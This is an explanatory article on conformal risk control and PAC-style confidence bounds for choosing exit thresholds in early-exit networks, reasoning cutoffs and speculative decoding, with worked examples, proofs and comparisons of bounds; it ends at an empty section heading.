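# Conformal risk control and PAC-style bounds for early-exit and other adaptive-compute models

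## How does a model that stops early work, and which of its errors can be bounded?

An adaptive-compute model is a machine-learning model that adjusts how much computation it uses for each input. It answers easy inputs quickly and uses the full computation for hard ones, which reduces the average computation per input. Stopping early risks an error that the full computation might have corrected. Conformal risk control and PAC-style ("probably approximately correct") bounds are two families of statistical guarantees that keep such errors below a limit chosen by the operator. Both use a sample of example inputs to set the stopping rule, treat the model as a black box, and assume that the examples resemble later inputs. Conformal risk control bounds the error averaged over all the samples the operator might have drawn, while a PAC-style bound holds, with a stated confidence, for the sample the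 operator did draw.

Stopping early could save a good deal of computation. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) ran an eight-layer language model that summarised news articles, and used an oracle to stop work on each token (a word or piece of a word) at the first layer whose choice matched that of the last layer. This took an average of 1.53 layers per token, and the summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference summaries, against 38.32 for the full model. A deployed system, which has no such oracle, must infer from signals inside the model whether the answer has settled, and it is sometimes wrong.

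### The early-exit network

In an ordinary neural network an input passes through a stack of layers and only the last one yields an answer. An early-exit network has extra classifiers at some of the intermediate layers, so that it can answer from any of them. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, give the standard form. At exit l the classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer. The most probable one is the provisional answer, and its probability usually serves as the confidence score c_l, a number between 0 and 1. The network then compares c_l with the exit threshold λ. If c_l ≥ λ, it returns the provisional answer and skips the remaining layers; if not, it computes the next block of layers and repeats the comparison. With L exits in all, the exit taken is

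e = min{ l < L : c_l ≥ λ }, or e = L if no exit reaches λ.

An input that reaches the last exit stops there without a test. The earlier exits usually share a single threshold λ. Separate thresholds would probably save some additional compute, but they would make the search for a safe setting much larger.

In a made-up example, a network with four equally spaced exits classifies a photograph of a husky. Exit 1 predicts "wolf" with confidence 0.46, and exits 2, 3 and 4 predict "husky" with confidence 0.68, 0.87 and 0.95. The network stops at the first exit whose confidence reaches the threshold λ. At λ = 0.4 it stops at exit 1 and returns "wolf". At λ = 0.6 it stops at exit 2 and returns "husky" after half the work. At λ = 0.8 it returns the same answer from exit 3 after three quarters of the work, and at λ = 0.9 it runs to exit 4. A larger λ is therefore more cautious, and an operator can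 adjust it without changing the network's weights.

Language models fit the scheme with small changes. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) describes using an "unembedding" matrix at each layer to convert the model's internal state into probabilities over the possible outputs. The system then compares its confidence with λ as before. Schuster and colleagues repeat the test for every token. Computing later tokens requires the internal states of earlier ones at every layer, so the system approximates the states of skipped layers by copying the last computed state. Some systems measure confidence by the margin between the two most probable answers, or train a small classifier to predict whether stopping is safe. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) also lists rules that stop once several consecutive exits agree or enough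 exits vote for the same answer.

None of these scores is an error rate. If a confidence of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of being right, choosing λ would amount to choosing how often a stopped answer may be wrong. But the scores of real networks can be badly off, and better calibration does not fully solve the problem. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) points to inputs that no exit can classify correctly. A well-calibrated network gives such an input low confidence at every exit, so it runs to full depth and still gets the answer wrong. The paper also proves that if every exit reported the true probability of every answer for every input, all exits would be identical and the later ones pointless. Operators therefore have to measure the error rate that a given λ produces.

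### Other systems of the same form

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and cutting the chain short is an early exit in time instead of depth. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) treats the two problems as conceptually the same. A confidence signal is updated after each chunk of reasoning, and the model stops when the signal first reaches λ. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, a word problem about two people's ages whose answer is 109. It reasoned for 1,060 tokens. When they closed the reasoning early and asked for an answer after 0, 128, 256, 384, 512, 768 and 1,024 tokens, they got 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. The answer was correct at every check from 512 tokens on, but stopping at 256 would have made it wrong. The threshold can also be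 a fixed token budget for all questions, where a longer budget is more cautious.

A switch between thinking and non-thinking modes is an early-exit network with two exits. In *PAC Reasoning* (2025), a fast model answers first without reasoning at length, and a score U between 0 and 1 expresses the uncertainty of its answer. If U is below a threshold u, the system keeps the fast answer; otherwise the slower thinking model answers. Raising u accepts more fast answers, which is the opposite of the effect of raising λ, so λ corresponds to 1 − u. With u fixed at 0.05 on a set of logic puzzles, one version of the switch sent 77% of them to the thinking model. Because the fast model had already answered every puzzle, the pair used about 35% more tokens than the thinking model would have used alone.

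Speculative decoding lets a small model draft several tokens, which a large model then checks in a single pass. In the original algorithm, from *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2023), the check leaves the output exactly as the large model would have produced it, so there is no added error to bound. *Speculative Decoding with Big Little Decoder* (Kim, Mangalam and colleagues, 2023) accepts some deviation for speed. The small model drafts tokens until its confidence falls below a fallback threshold, and the large model then compares its own probabilities with the small model's at every drafted position. At the first position where the two differ by more than a rollback threshold, the large model replaces the drafted token with its own and discards the rest of the draft. A higher rollback threshold keeps more of the draft, so this scale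 too runs opposite to λ. Jazbec and colleagues fix the fallback threshold at 0.5 and calibrate only the rollback threshold.

### Four ways to count an error

To choose λ, the operator collects a calibration set: n examples that played no part in training and that come from the same population as the inputs the model will later serve. A loss ℓ(λ) then says how bad the output at threshold λ is on one input, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The true risk R(λ) is the average loss over the whole population. Nobody can observe it. The measured risk is the average over the sample at hand,

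R̂(λ) = (1/n) · [ℓ₁(λ) + … + ℓₙ(λ)],

and the operator wants a λ whose true risk is at most the risk target α, which some papers write as ε.

How useful a bound on the risk is depends on the loss used to define that risk. The table below lists ten invented multiple-choice questions, with the answer an early-exit system gives at a fixed λ and the answer the full computation gives.

| Input | Correct | Early-exit system | Full model | Absolute error | Performance gap | Disagreement | Lost-correct |
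|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | B | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | C | C | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | D | D | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | A | D | D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | B | C | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | C | A | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | D | D | B | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | A | B | B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | B | C | D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Measured risk** | | | | **0.5** | **0.1** | **0.4** | **0.2** |

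Absolute error is the share of wrong answers, here five in ten. It is what a user of the system experiences, but no threshold can push it much below the error of the full model. The full model in the table gets four questions wrong, so a target of 0.3 may well be out of reach for every λ. Wang and colleagues use a variant that charges a wrong answer only when the model stopped early, still divided by the number of all inputs. (Dividing by the early-stopped inputs alone gives a different and stricter quantity.)

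The performance gap is the loss of the early-exit system minus the loss of the full model, or 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Input 8 counts as −1 because the early answer was right and the full model's answer was wrong. Jazbec and colleagues control this risk when they have labelled data. This risk and the next two are all zero when every input runs to the end, so a safe setting always exists, even if it saves no computation.

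Disagreement is the share of inputs on which the early answer differs from the full model's, which is four in ten in the table. Measuring it requires only running the full model on the calibration inputs, without knowing the correct answers. Schuster and colleagues offer it for tasks where labels are scarce, but warn that it may be needlessly strict when several outputs would be acceptable. For example, input 8 counts against the system even though stopping early improved the answer, and input 10 counts even though both answers are wrong.

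Lost-correct risk is the share of all inputs that only the full computation answers correctly. Inputs 6 and 7 qualify, which gives 0.2. Dong and colleagues build their method on this risk, and the loss that *PAC Reasoning* uses for questions with checkable answers is the same one. Its relation to the gap is exact. The drop in accuracy equals the inputs lost minus the inputs gained, 0.2 − 0.1 in the table, so a bound on lost-correct risk also bounds the drop in accuracy. And since a lost input is always one on which the two answers differ, the three relative risks fall in a fixed order for right-or-wrong answers:

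performance gap ≤ lost-correct risk ≤ disagreement.

An operator without labels can therefore bound the accuracy drop by bounding the disagreement, but the model will stop early less often than it could.

All three compare the system with its own full computation, so a small value does not show that the full computation is reliable. If the full model gets every question wrong, the lost-correct risk is zero at every threshold, and a procedure that controls only this risk will allow stopping at the first exit. Milder versions of this occur in practice. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, Dong and colleagues measured 63.0% accuracy for Qwen3-32B with full reasoning and 62.3% with their learned stopping rule, which saved 19% of the tokens. The gap is under one percentage point, but the system still gets more than a third of the questions wrong. Jazbec and colleagues call their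 own risks "quite agnostic" to the network's actual performance. Anyone who needs a limit on wrong answers has to bound absolute error, or measure the full model's error separately and add it to the gap.

### Why the obvious threshold overshoots

With a loss and a calibration set in hand, the obvious procedure is to try a grid of thresholds and keep the smallest one whose measured risk meets the target:

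λ̂ = min{ λ : R̂(λ) ≤ α }.

This naive threshold saves the most computation among those that appear safe, but the search favours thresholds that look safer on the calibration set than they are. Suppose n = 100 and α = 0.05, so that a threshold passes if it causes at most five errors. By the binomial distribution, a threshold with a true risk of 7% still passes in about 29% of calibration sets, and one with a true risk just above 5% passes in about 61%. If the grid contains a threshold just above 5%, and the true risk never rises with λ, the naive rule selects that threshold or a more aggressive one whenever it passes. The rule then exceeds the target risk in more than half of calibration sets, although most of the violations will be small.

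Wang and colleagues observed this on competition mathematics questions, which they split at random 40 times. For each split, they chose thresholds for Qwen3-8B on 50 questions and measured the risk on the rest. The naive rule kept the average risk across the splits within the target, but many individual runs exceeded it. An operator has only one calibration set, and so gets the risk of a single run rather than the average. In a further experiment with 8, 16 or 40 calibration questions, the advantage of a corrected rule over the naive one grew as the set shrank.

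*PAC Reasoning* reports that the naive rule exceeded its target loss even when averaged over 100 repetitions. The average loss was 0.035 against a target of 0.03 on mathematics problems, and about 0.095 against 0.08 on logic puzzles. For a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises with λ, chance can lift the long-run average above the target by at most about 1/n. That is 0.002 for the 500 puzzles in the calibration set, so most of the excess on the logic puzzles probably has another source. Run-to-run violations are better understood, and the usual remedy is to add a margin to the measured risk before comparing it with α. The margin shrinks as the calibration set grows, and its size also depends on whether the operator wants the target to hold on average over calibration sets or with high probability for the one actually drawn.

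## What does conformal risk control promise?

Conformal risk control uses the smaller of the two margins. For a loss between 0 and 1, it tightens the target by less than 1/n, which is enough to keep the true risk within α on average over the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) generalises conformal prediction, an older technique for quantifying the uncertainty of a black-box model. The argument is easier to follow for conformal prediction, so this section starts there.

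### Split conformal prediction

A classifier normally returns one label. Conformal prediction makes it return a set of labels that contains the right one with a probability chosen by the user, such as 90%. The set is larger where the model is unsure. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the idea from the late 1990s. The split version, which dates from 2002, sets aside a separate calibration set so that the model needs training only once. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the standard account.

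The method starts from a score s(x, y), which measures how badly the label y fits the input x according to the trained model. For a classifier the score can be one minus the probability that the model assigns to y. For a numerical prediction f(x) it is often the distance |y − f(x)|. The operator computes the score of the true label on each of the n calibration examples and sorts the results from smallest to largest. The cutoff q̂ is the score in position

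⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set for a new input x contains every label that scores no worse than the cutoff, C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂ }. If the next input is X_{n+1} and its true label is Y_{n+1}, the coverage guarantee is

P( Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1}) ) ≥ 1 − α.

With 40 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the formula gives position ⌈0.9 × 41⌉ = 37. If there are no ties, the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 41 ranks, so it is at or below the 37th calibration score with probability 37/41, or 90.2%. Using position 36, which is 90% of 40, would lower that probability to 36/41, or 87.8%. The "+1" in the formula counts the new example. When the calibration set is very small, there may be no suitable cutoff. With n = 8, the formula gives position 9, but there are only 8 scores, so the prediction set has to include every label.

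The claim about ranks depends on exchangeability. A list of examples is exchangeable if reordering the examples does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent. An operator who shuffles a log of past requests and sets some aside for calibration therefore has exchangeable examples. Given n + 1 exchangeable examples as an unordered collection, each is equally likely to be the test example.

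The model and its score must be fixed before calibration begins. If a network's exit classifiers had trained on the calibration examples, they would probably do better on those examples than on new inputs, and the losses on the two would no longer be exchangeable. A change in the inputs the deployed model receives also breaks exchangeability.

The probability in the coverage guarantee is taken over both the calibration set and the test example. Suppose someone repeatedly draws n new calibration examples, computes a cutoff from them, draws one new test example and records whether the prediction set misses its label. In the long run, at most a share α of these repetitions end in a miss. An operator instead draws one calibration set and uses its cutoff for thousands of inputs. For n = 500 and α = 0.1, *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) reports a 48%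 chance of drawing a calibration set whose cutoff gives a miss rate above 10%. This is consistent with the guarantee because other calibration sets give miss rates below 10%, and the average over all calibration sets is at most 10%.

### From prediction sets to exit thresholds

An early-exit network returns a single answer, so there is no set to cover the truth. Angelopoulos and colleagues kept the reasoning about ranks and replaced the event "the set misses the label" with a general loss ℓ(λ). Their theorem requires the n + 1 loss functions, one for each calibration example and one for the test example, to be exchangeable. It also sets four conditions on the loss:

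- It never exceeds a known number B.
- It never rises with λ on any single input.
- It is right-continuous in λ, a technical condition that matters only when λ can take a continuum of values.
- At the most cautious setting, λ_max, it is at most α on every input.

The rule then selects

λ̂_CRC = min{ λ : (n/(n+1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α },

or λ_max if no λ qualifies, and the guarantee is

E[ ℓ_{n+1}(λ̂_CRC) ] ≤ α.

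As with coverage, the expectation is over both the calibration set and the test example. When the draws are independent, it equals the true risk R(λ̂_CRC) averaged over calibration sets, which is the form Jazbec and colleagues use for early-exit networks.

Multiplying the rule by n + 1 makes it easier to read:

ℓ₁(λ) + … + ℓₙ(λ) + B ≤ (n + 1)α.

The operator adds one imaginary example with the worst possible loss, B, to the n calibration inputs and requires the average loss over all n + 1 to be at most the target, α. Equivalently, the risk measured on the calibration inputs must be at most α − (B − α)/n. In the earlier example with 100 calibration inputs and a target of 5%, this allows at most four errors instead of five. B is 1 for the four ways of counting an error in the previous section, and 2 for the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which Jazbec and colleagues also control.

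For a right-or-wrong loss and a target below 1, the condition on λ_max requires the loss to be zero on every input when the model uses its full computation. Disagreement, lost-correct risk, the performance gap and the variant of absolute error that Wang and colleagues use all satisfy this condition, but plain absolute error does not. With plain absolute error, the average loss can exceed α even if the full model's error rate is slightly below α, because in an unlucky sample the rule falls back on the full model, which already makes more errors in that sample than the target allows.

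An early-exit network can violate the condition that the loss never rises as λ increases, because a later layer sometimes changes a correct answer to a wrong one. The rule can fail badly without that condition, although *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to suitably stable algorithms.

Split conformal prediction is the special case in which λ is the cutoff on the score. The prediction set is { y : s(x, y) ≤ λ }, and the loss on a calibration example is 1 if its true label scores above λ and 0 otherwise. Raising λ enlarges the set, so the loss can only fall. With B = 1, the rule becomes

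(number of scores above λ) + 1 ≤ (n + 1)α,

which holds exactly when at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of the n scores are at or below λ. The smallest such λ is the score in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, the same cutoff as before. For n = 40 and α = 0.1, at most three scores may lie above λ, which again gives the 37th.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator has 40 calibration inputs, a target of α = 0.1 and five candidate thresholds. The loss is lost-correct risk, and at λ = 1.0 every input runs to the end. The figures below are invented. Any input lost at one threshold is also lost at all lower ones.

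| λ | Inputs lost, of 40 | Measured risk | (Inputs lost + 1) / 41 | Average computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 0.225 | 0.244 | 41% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.150 | 0.171 | 52% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.100 | 0.122 | 63% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.073 | 78% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 100% |

The naive rule selects λ = 0.8, where the measured risk just meets the target. Conformal risk control rejects this threshold because 5/41 is above 0.1, and selects λ = 0.9. The higher threshold raises the average computation from 63% to 78% of the full model's.

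The coarse grid accounts for part of that penalty. The rule allowed three lost inputs, since 4/41 is 0.098, and a candidate between 0.8 and 0.9 might have lost exactly three. The operator could have included many more candidates from the start without weakening the guarantee, because the proof doesn't depend on how many there are.

The rule also requires a minimum number of calibration inputs, because B/(n + 1) must not exceed α even when every calibration loss is zero. For B = 1, the minimum is 9 inputs at a target of 10% and 99 at a target of 1%. With fewer inputs, the rule always falls back on the full computation.

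### Why the rule works

The guarantee is difficult to prove because λ̂_CRC depends on the n calibration examples but not on the test example. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore use a second threshold in their proof, which depends on all n + 1 examples in the same way.

Suppose that someone knew the test example's loss at every λ. They could compute the average loss over all n + 1 examples, R̂_{n+1}(λ), and select

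λ* = min{ λ : R̂_{n+1}(λ) ≤ α }.

Nobody can compute λ* in practice, but it always exists because every loss is at most α at λ_max. Right-continuity ensures that the minimum is attained, so the average loss at λ* is at most α. On a finite grid of thresholds, the minimum is always attained. On a continuous range, a network that stops when its confidence is greater than or equal to λ has a loss that is left-continuous, but stopping only when the confidence is strictly greater than λ makes the loss right-continuous.

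The next step compares the two thresholds, and here the bound B enters. The test example's loss is at most B, so

R̂_{n+1}(λ) ≤ (n/(n+1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1).

Any λ that passes the operator's rule therefore also satisfies R̂_{n+1}(λ) ≤ α, so λ* ≤ λ̂_CRC. This means the deployed threshold is at least as cautious as the one chosen with full knowledge. In the worked example, the operator deploys 0.9. If the 41st input is not lost at 0.8, the total there stays at four, 4/41 is below 0.1, and λ* is 0.8. If it is lost at 0.8, the total rises to five, 5/41 is above 0.1, and λ* is 0.9.

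Monotonicity turns this ordering of thresholds into an ordering of losses. Since the test example's loss never rises with λ,

ℓ_{n+1}(λ̂_CRC) ≤ ℓ_{n+1}(λ*).

The last step is to bound the expected loss at λ*. Reordering the n + 1 examples does not change λ*, so λ* is fixed given the unordered collection of examples. By exchangeability, the test example is equally likely to be any member of that collection. Its expected loss at λ* is therefore the average R̂_{n+1}(λ*), which is at most α by construction. For instance, if four of the 41 inputs are lost at λ* = 0.8, the test input is one of those four with probability 4/41, or 9.8%. The bound holds for every collection, so it also holds on average across collections, which completes the proof.

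The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the model or the shape of the data distribution, and it does not require a large n. If the confidence score has little to do with correctness, the guarantee still holds, but the rule tends to set higher thresholds and so saves less computation.

### How little the rule wastes

A guarantee of this kind could be valid and still too cautious to be useful. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also prove a lower bound:

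E[ ℓ_{n+1}(λ̂_CRC) ] ≥ α − 2B/(n+1).

The lower bound on the average risk requires independent draws, nonnegative losses and, for any fixed λ, zero probability that an example's loss jumps there. Under these conditions, with 1,000 calibration examples and B = 1, the average risk lies between α − 0.002 and α.

The average risk can fall below the target for two reasons. First, the rule assumes the unseen example has the maximum loss B when its actual loss may be zero, which accounts for at most B/(n + 1) of the gap. Second, the measured risk falls in jumps as λ rises, so it may be somewhat below the target at the selected threshold. If the losses of different examples jump at different values of λ, only one example changes at a time, so no jump in the average over n + 1 examples can exceed B/(n + 1). The total gap is then at most 2B/(n + 1). The factor of 2 cannot be reduced for general losses,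 but it falls to 1 for prediction sets with continuous scores. The five-point grid in the worked example does not meet the condition on jumps, because several inputs can change between 0.8 and 0.9, so its average risk may be further below the target.

The margin can be this small because conformal risk control bounds the risk on average over calibration sets, so lucky draws can offset unlucky ones. With n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and a right-or-wrong loss, the margin is 0.9/1,000, or 0.0009. The measured risk of a threshold whose true risk is 10% has a standard deviation of about 0.0095, roughly ten times the margin. A method that had to withstand fluctuations of that size would need a margin that shrinks like 1/√n.

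The unused part of the budget is larger for small calibration sets. Bai and Ramdas (2026) recover most of it in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*. For each possible next example, they add it to the calibration set, treat each of the n + 1 examples in turn as the test example, and compute how much of the total budget (n + 1)α the original rule would leave unused. They then divide this remainder equally among the n + 1 positions and lower the threshold as far as the shares allow. The new rule has the same guarantee and is never more cautious than the original.

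In an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, Bai and Ramdas used 50 calibration examples and a target risk of 15%. The original rule reached an average risk of 14.21%. Repeated refinement raised this to 14.95% and cut the average prediction set from 10.77 labels to 8.92. Early-exit systems may benefit less. With a right-or-wrong loss, lowering the threshold raises the loss of some possible input by a full unit, more than an equal share of the remainder can cover, so the operator would have to divide the remainder differently.

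### The threshold that the operator deploys

The guarantee applies to the procedure, not to the particular threshold it selects. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) notes that, in its own use of the method, the expectation is a mean over all possible calibration and test data, so the bound need not hold for every calibration set. The bound on the expectation alone only weakly limits the chance of selecting a threshold with high risk. If the loss is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the true risk reaches twice the target with probability at most one half.

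In practice the spread is much narrower. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on four tasks, each with 1,000 random splits into calibration and validation data. In the first task, a model marks the pixels that show a gut polyp in a medical image, and the loss is the share of polyp pixels it misses.

| Task | Loss | n | Target | Mean risk | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp segmentation | Share of polyp pixels missed | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
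| Labelling objects in photographs | Share of true labels missed | 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |
| Classification in a hierarchy of categories | Scaled distance from the true category | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 |
| Question answering | One minus the best word overlap with a correct answer | 2,500 | 0.30 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 |

All four means are just below their targets, as expected from the two bounds. But the risk varies between splits by much more than the gap between mean and target. For polyps, the gap is 0.0013 and the standard deviation is 0.0114. If the 1,000 results roughly follow a normal curve, about 45% of the splits had a measured risk above the target of 0.10. Some of this variation comes from measuring the risk on only 781 validation images per split, so the true risk of the chosen thresholds probably varied less than the measured risk.

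Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, object that methods of this kind control a loss averaged over many unobserved datasets, when the operator wants to know about the one in hand. They derive a probability distribution that serves as a pessimistic estimate of the true risk given the observed losses. Conformal risk control compares only the mean of this distribution, (ℓ₁(λ) + … + ℓₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1), with α, so it does not account for the distribution's spread.

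The width of the distribution matters in the worked example. At λ = 0.9 the system lost two of 40 inputs, and the mean is 0.073, below the target of 0.1. But a threshold with a true risk of 10% would lose two inputs or fewer in about 22% of calibration sets, so Snell and Griffiths's bound gives a probability of at least 78% that the true risk at λ = 0.9 meets the target. An operator who wanted a probability of at least 95% from the same 40 inputs would have to reject that threshold too, leaving only the full computation.

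## What does a PAC-style bound on the gap between measured and true error promise?

An operator who wants a stated probability for the one calibration set in hand needs a high-probability guarantee. Its basic ingredient is an upper confidence bound on the true risk. For a system with true risk R and measured risk R̂ on n examples, the statement has the form

P( R ≤ R̂ + margin ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In "probably approximately correct", "probably" refers to the probability 1 − δ that the statement holds, and "approximately" refers to the margin. The operator chooses the failure probability δ, often 5% or 10%. Van der Laan (2026) explains in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* that a smaller δ makes the statement more likely to hold but enlarges the margin.

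The probability is over draws of the sample. If someone repeated the test many times with new examples each time, the bound would be false in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. The operator cannot tell whether the actual sample gives a false bound, and if it does, the guarantee does not limit how far the true risk exceeds the bound.

The error rate on the next batch of requests fluctuates around the true risk, so it can exceed the bound even when the true risk does not. For a loss between 0 and 1, *PAC Reasoning* accounts for this by adding a term to the failure probability. If the true risk is at most α with probability 1 − δ, the average loss on N new inputs exceeds α + t with probability at most δ + exp(−2Nt²). For N = 1,000 and t = 0.04, the exponential term is about 4%.

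### Origins in learning theory

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which classes of logical rule a computer can learn from examples in a feasible time. He called a class learnable if some algorithm, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, finds a rule that gives no false positives and misses at most a fraction 1/h of positive cases. With h = 20, the algorithm has at least a 95% chance of finding a rule that misses at most 5% of positive cases. He used one parameter for both limits for simplicity, but noted that two would be more precise. Later work uses two, a tolerated error and a failure probability. Valiant also required the running time to grow only polynomially with h and the size of the problem, a condition that PAC-style bounds on a risk usually drop.

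The margin goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. By the law of large numbers, the measured frequency of a single event approaches its probability as the sample grows. Vapnik and Chervonenkis studied when this holds for a whole class of events at once, judged from the same sample. This matters to anyone who looks at the data before choosing a model, because the bound must then hold for whichever model they choose.

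### Auditing a frozen model

The bound is simplest when a developer fixes the network's weights and exit threshold before an auditor draws n new examples and counts the errors. In this case, the bound does not depend on the size of the network. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) describes this as a protocol between a learner, who must commit first, and a verifier.

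The examples must be independent draws from the population of interest, a stronger condition than the exchangeability that conformal risk control needs. For example, 400 questions from 20 long conversations usually carry less information than 400 unrelated questions.

Suppose the auditor finds 12 errors in 400 tests, so that R̂ is 3%, and accepts a failure probability of 5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives the best-known margin for a loss between 0 and 1:

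R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Here the margin is √(2.996/800), or 6.1 percentage points, and the upper bound is 9.1%. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The margin grows slowly as δ shrinks, reaching 9.3 points at δ = 0.1%.

The proof asks how likely a measured risk of t or less is when the true risk R is higher than t. For any s > 0, the losses add up to at most nt exactly when exp(−s · sum of losses) is at least exp(−snt). Markov's inequality bounds the probability of this by the expected value of the first expression divided by the second. Because the examples are independent, the expected value is a product of n factors, one for each example. The curve exp(−sℓ) lies below the straight line between its values at ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1, so each factor is at most 1 − R + R·exp(−s). Choosing the best s then gives

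P( R̂ ≤ t ) ≤ exp( −n · kl(t, R) ), where kl(t, R) = t ln(t/R) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − R)).

The simple margin follows because kl(t, R) is at least 2(R − t)². This inequality makes the bound much looser when errors are rare, because it treats every loss as if it varied as much as a fair coin flip, and an error with a probability of 3% varies far less. Without the inequality, the bound in the example falls from 9.1% to 5.6%.

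For right-or-wrong losses, the auditor doesn't need inequalities, because the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The exact upper bound is the largest error rate p at which k or fewer errors in n tests still have a probability of at least δ. For 12 errors in 400 tests, it is 4.8%. The bound is below the true risk only if the error count is so low that, under the true risk, a count that low or lower has a probability less than δ, so the bound fails with probability less than δ. Clopper and Pearson published the method in 1934, and Langford recommends it as the standard way to report a classifier's error. In this example, the auditor can certify a risk target of 5% with the exact bound but not with either form of Hoeffding's inequality. One more error would raise the exact bound to 5.1%.

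Many people instead treat the measured risk as normally distributed. This gives a lower figure, 4.4%, but no guarantee at this sample size. The approximation is worst when errors are rare. If the auditor finds no errors, the estimated variance is zero and so is the upper bound. Yet a system with a true risk of 0.5% makes no errors in about 13% of tests of this size, so the normal bound fails at least that often when it should fail at most 5% of the time. The exact bound for zero errors in 400 is 0.75%. *PAC Reasoning* uses a normal approximation by default, so its guarantee is only asymptotic unless the operator substitutes a finite-sample bound such as Hoeffding's.

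### Losses that are not simply right or wrong

The exact calculation covers absolute error, disagreement and lost-correct risk, but not the performance gap, which can be −1, 0 or 1 on an input, or graded losses such as the share of reference words that a summary misses. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) compares several bounds for such cases.

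The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound combines two inequalities. Bentkus showed that, for any loss between 0 and 1, the probability of a low measured risk is at most e ≈ 2.72 times the corresponding binomial probability, with the total loss rounded up to a whole number, so right-or-wrong losses are almost the worst case. The combined bound uses the smaller of this limit and the one from the kl formula. For 12 errors in 400, it gives an upper bound of 5.3% on the true error. Its weakness is that it depends only on the average loss, so a system that loses a little on every input can get the same bound as one that fails completely on a few.

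Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, use the variation in the losses as well. For every candidate value m of the true risk, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the losses will be lower than m. In the one-sided version that Bates and colleagues use, example i multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + νᵢ(m − ℓᵢ),

where the stake νᵢ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier losses. If m is the true risk, the game is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with one unit and cannot go into debt ever reaches 1/δ units with probability at most δ. The auditor can therefore rule out every m at which the gambler has reached 1/δ, or 20 units for δ = 5%. The lowest such m is the upper confidence bound.

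The betting method does better because it raises the stakes when earlier losses have varied little. In the extreme case where all 400 inputs have a loss of exactly 0.03, the simple Hoeffding bound is still 9.1% and the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound is still 5.3%, but the betting bound is about 3.8%. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals are special cases of betting that choose the stakes less flexibly.

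| Method | Bound for 12 errors in 400, δ = 5% | What it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | 9.1% | Only the range of the loss |
| Hoeffding, kl form | 5.6% | Rare errors vary less than common ones |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 5.3% | Right-or-wrong losses are nearly the worst case |
| Exact binomial | 4.8% | The exact distribution of the error count |
| Normal approximation | 4.4% | Large-sample behaviour, with no guarantee at n = 400 |

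Bates and colleagues simulated samples of 100 to 10,000 losses, with a million repetitions per setting. The betting bound was the tightest finite-sample bound for all the graded losses they tried, and about as good as Hoeffding–Bentkus for right-or-wrong losses. They recommend the betting bound for graded losses and the exact binomial bound for right-or-wrong ones. Their rule of thumb is that a sample is large enough when the upper bound is within 10% of the true risk. This requires around 1,000 examples at a risk of 10%, a few thousand at 1% and about 10,000 at 0.1%.

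Jazbec and colleagues use the betting bound for early-exit networks, and it suits the performance gap well. The gap has a range of 2 instead of 1, which doubles the simple Hoeffding margin in the example to 12.2 points. But the gap is zero for most inputs, so its variance is small, and the betting bound can give a smaller margin when the variance is small.

### When the same data also chose the threshold

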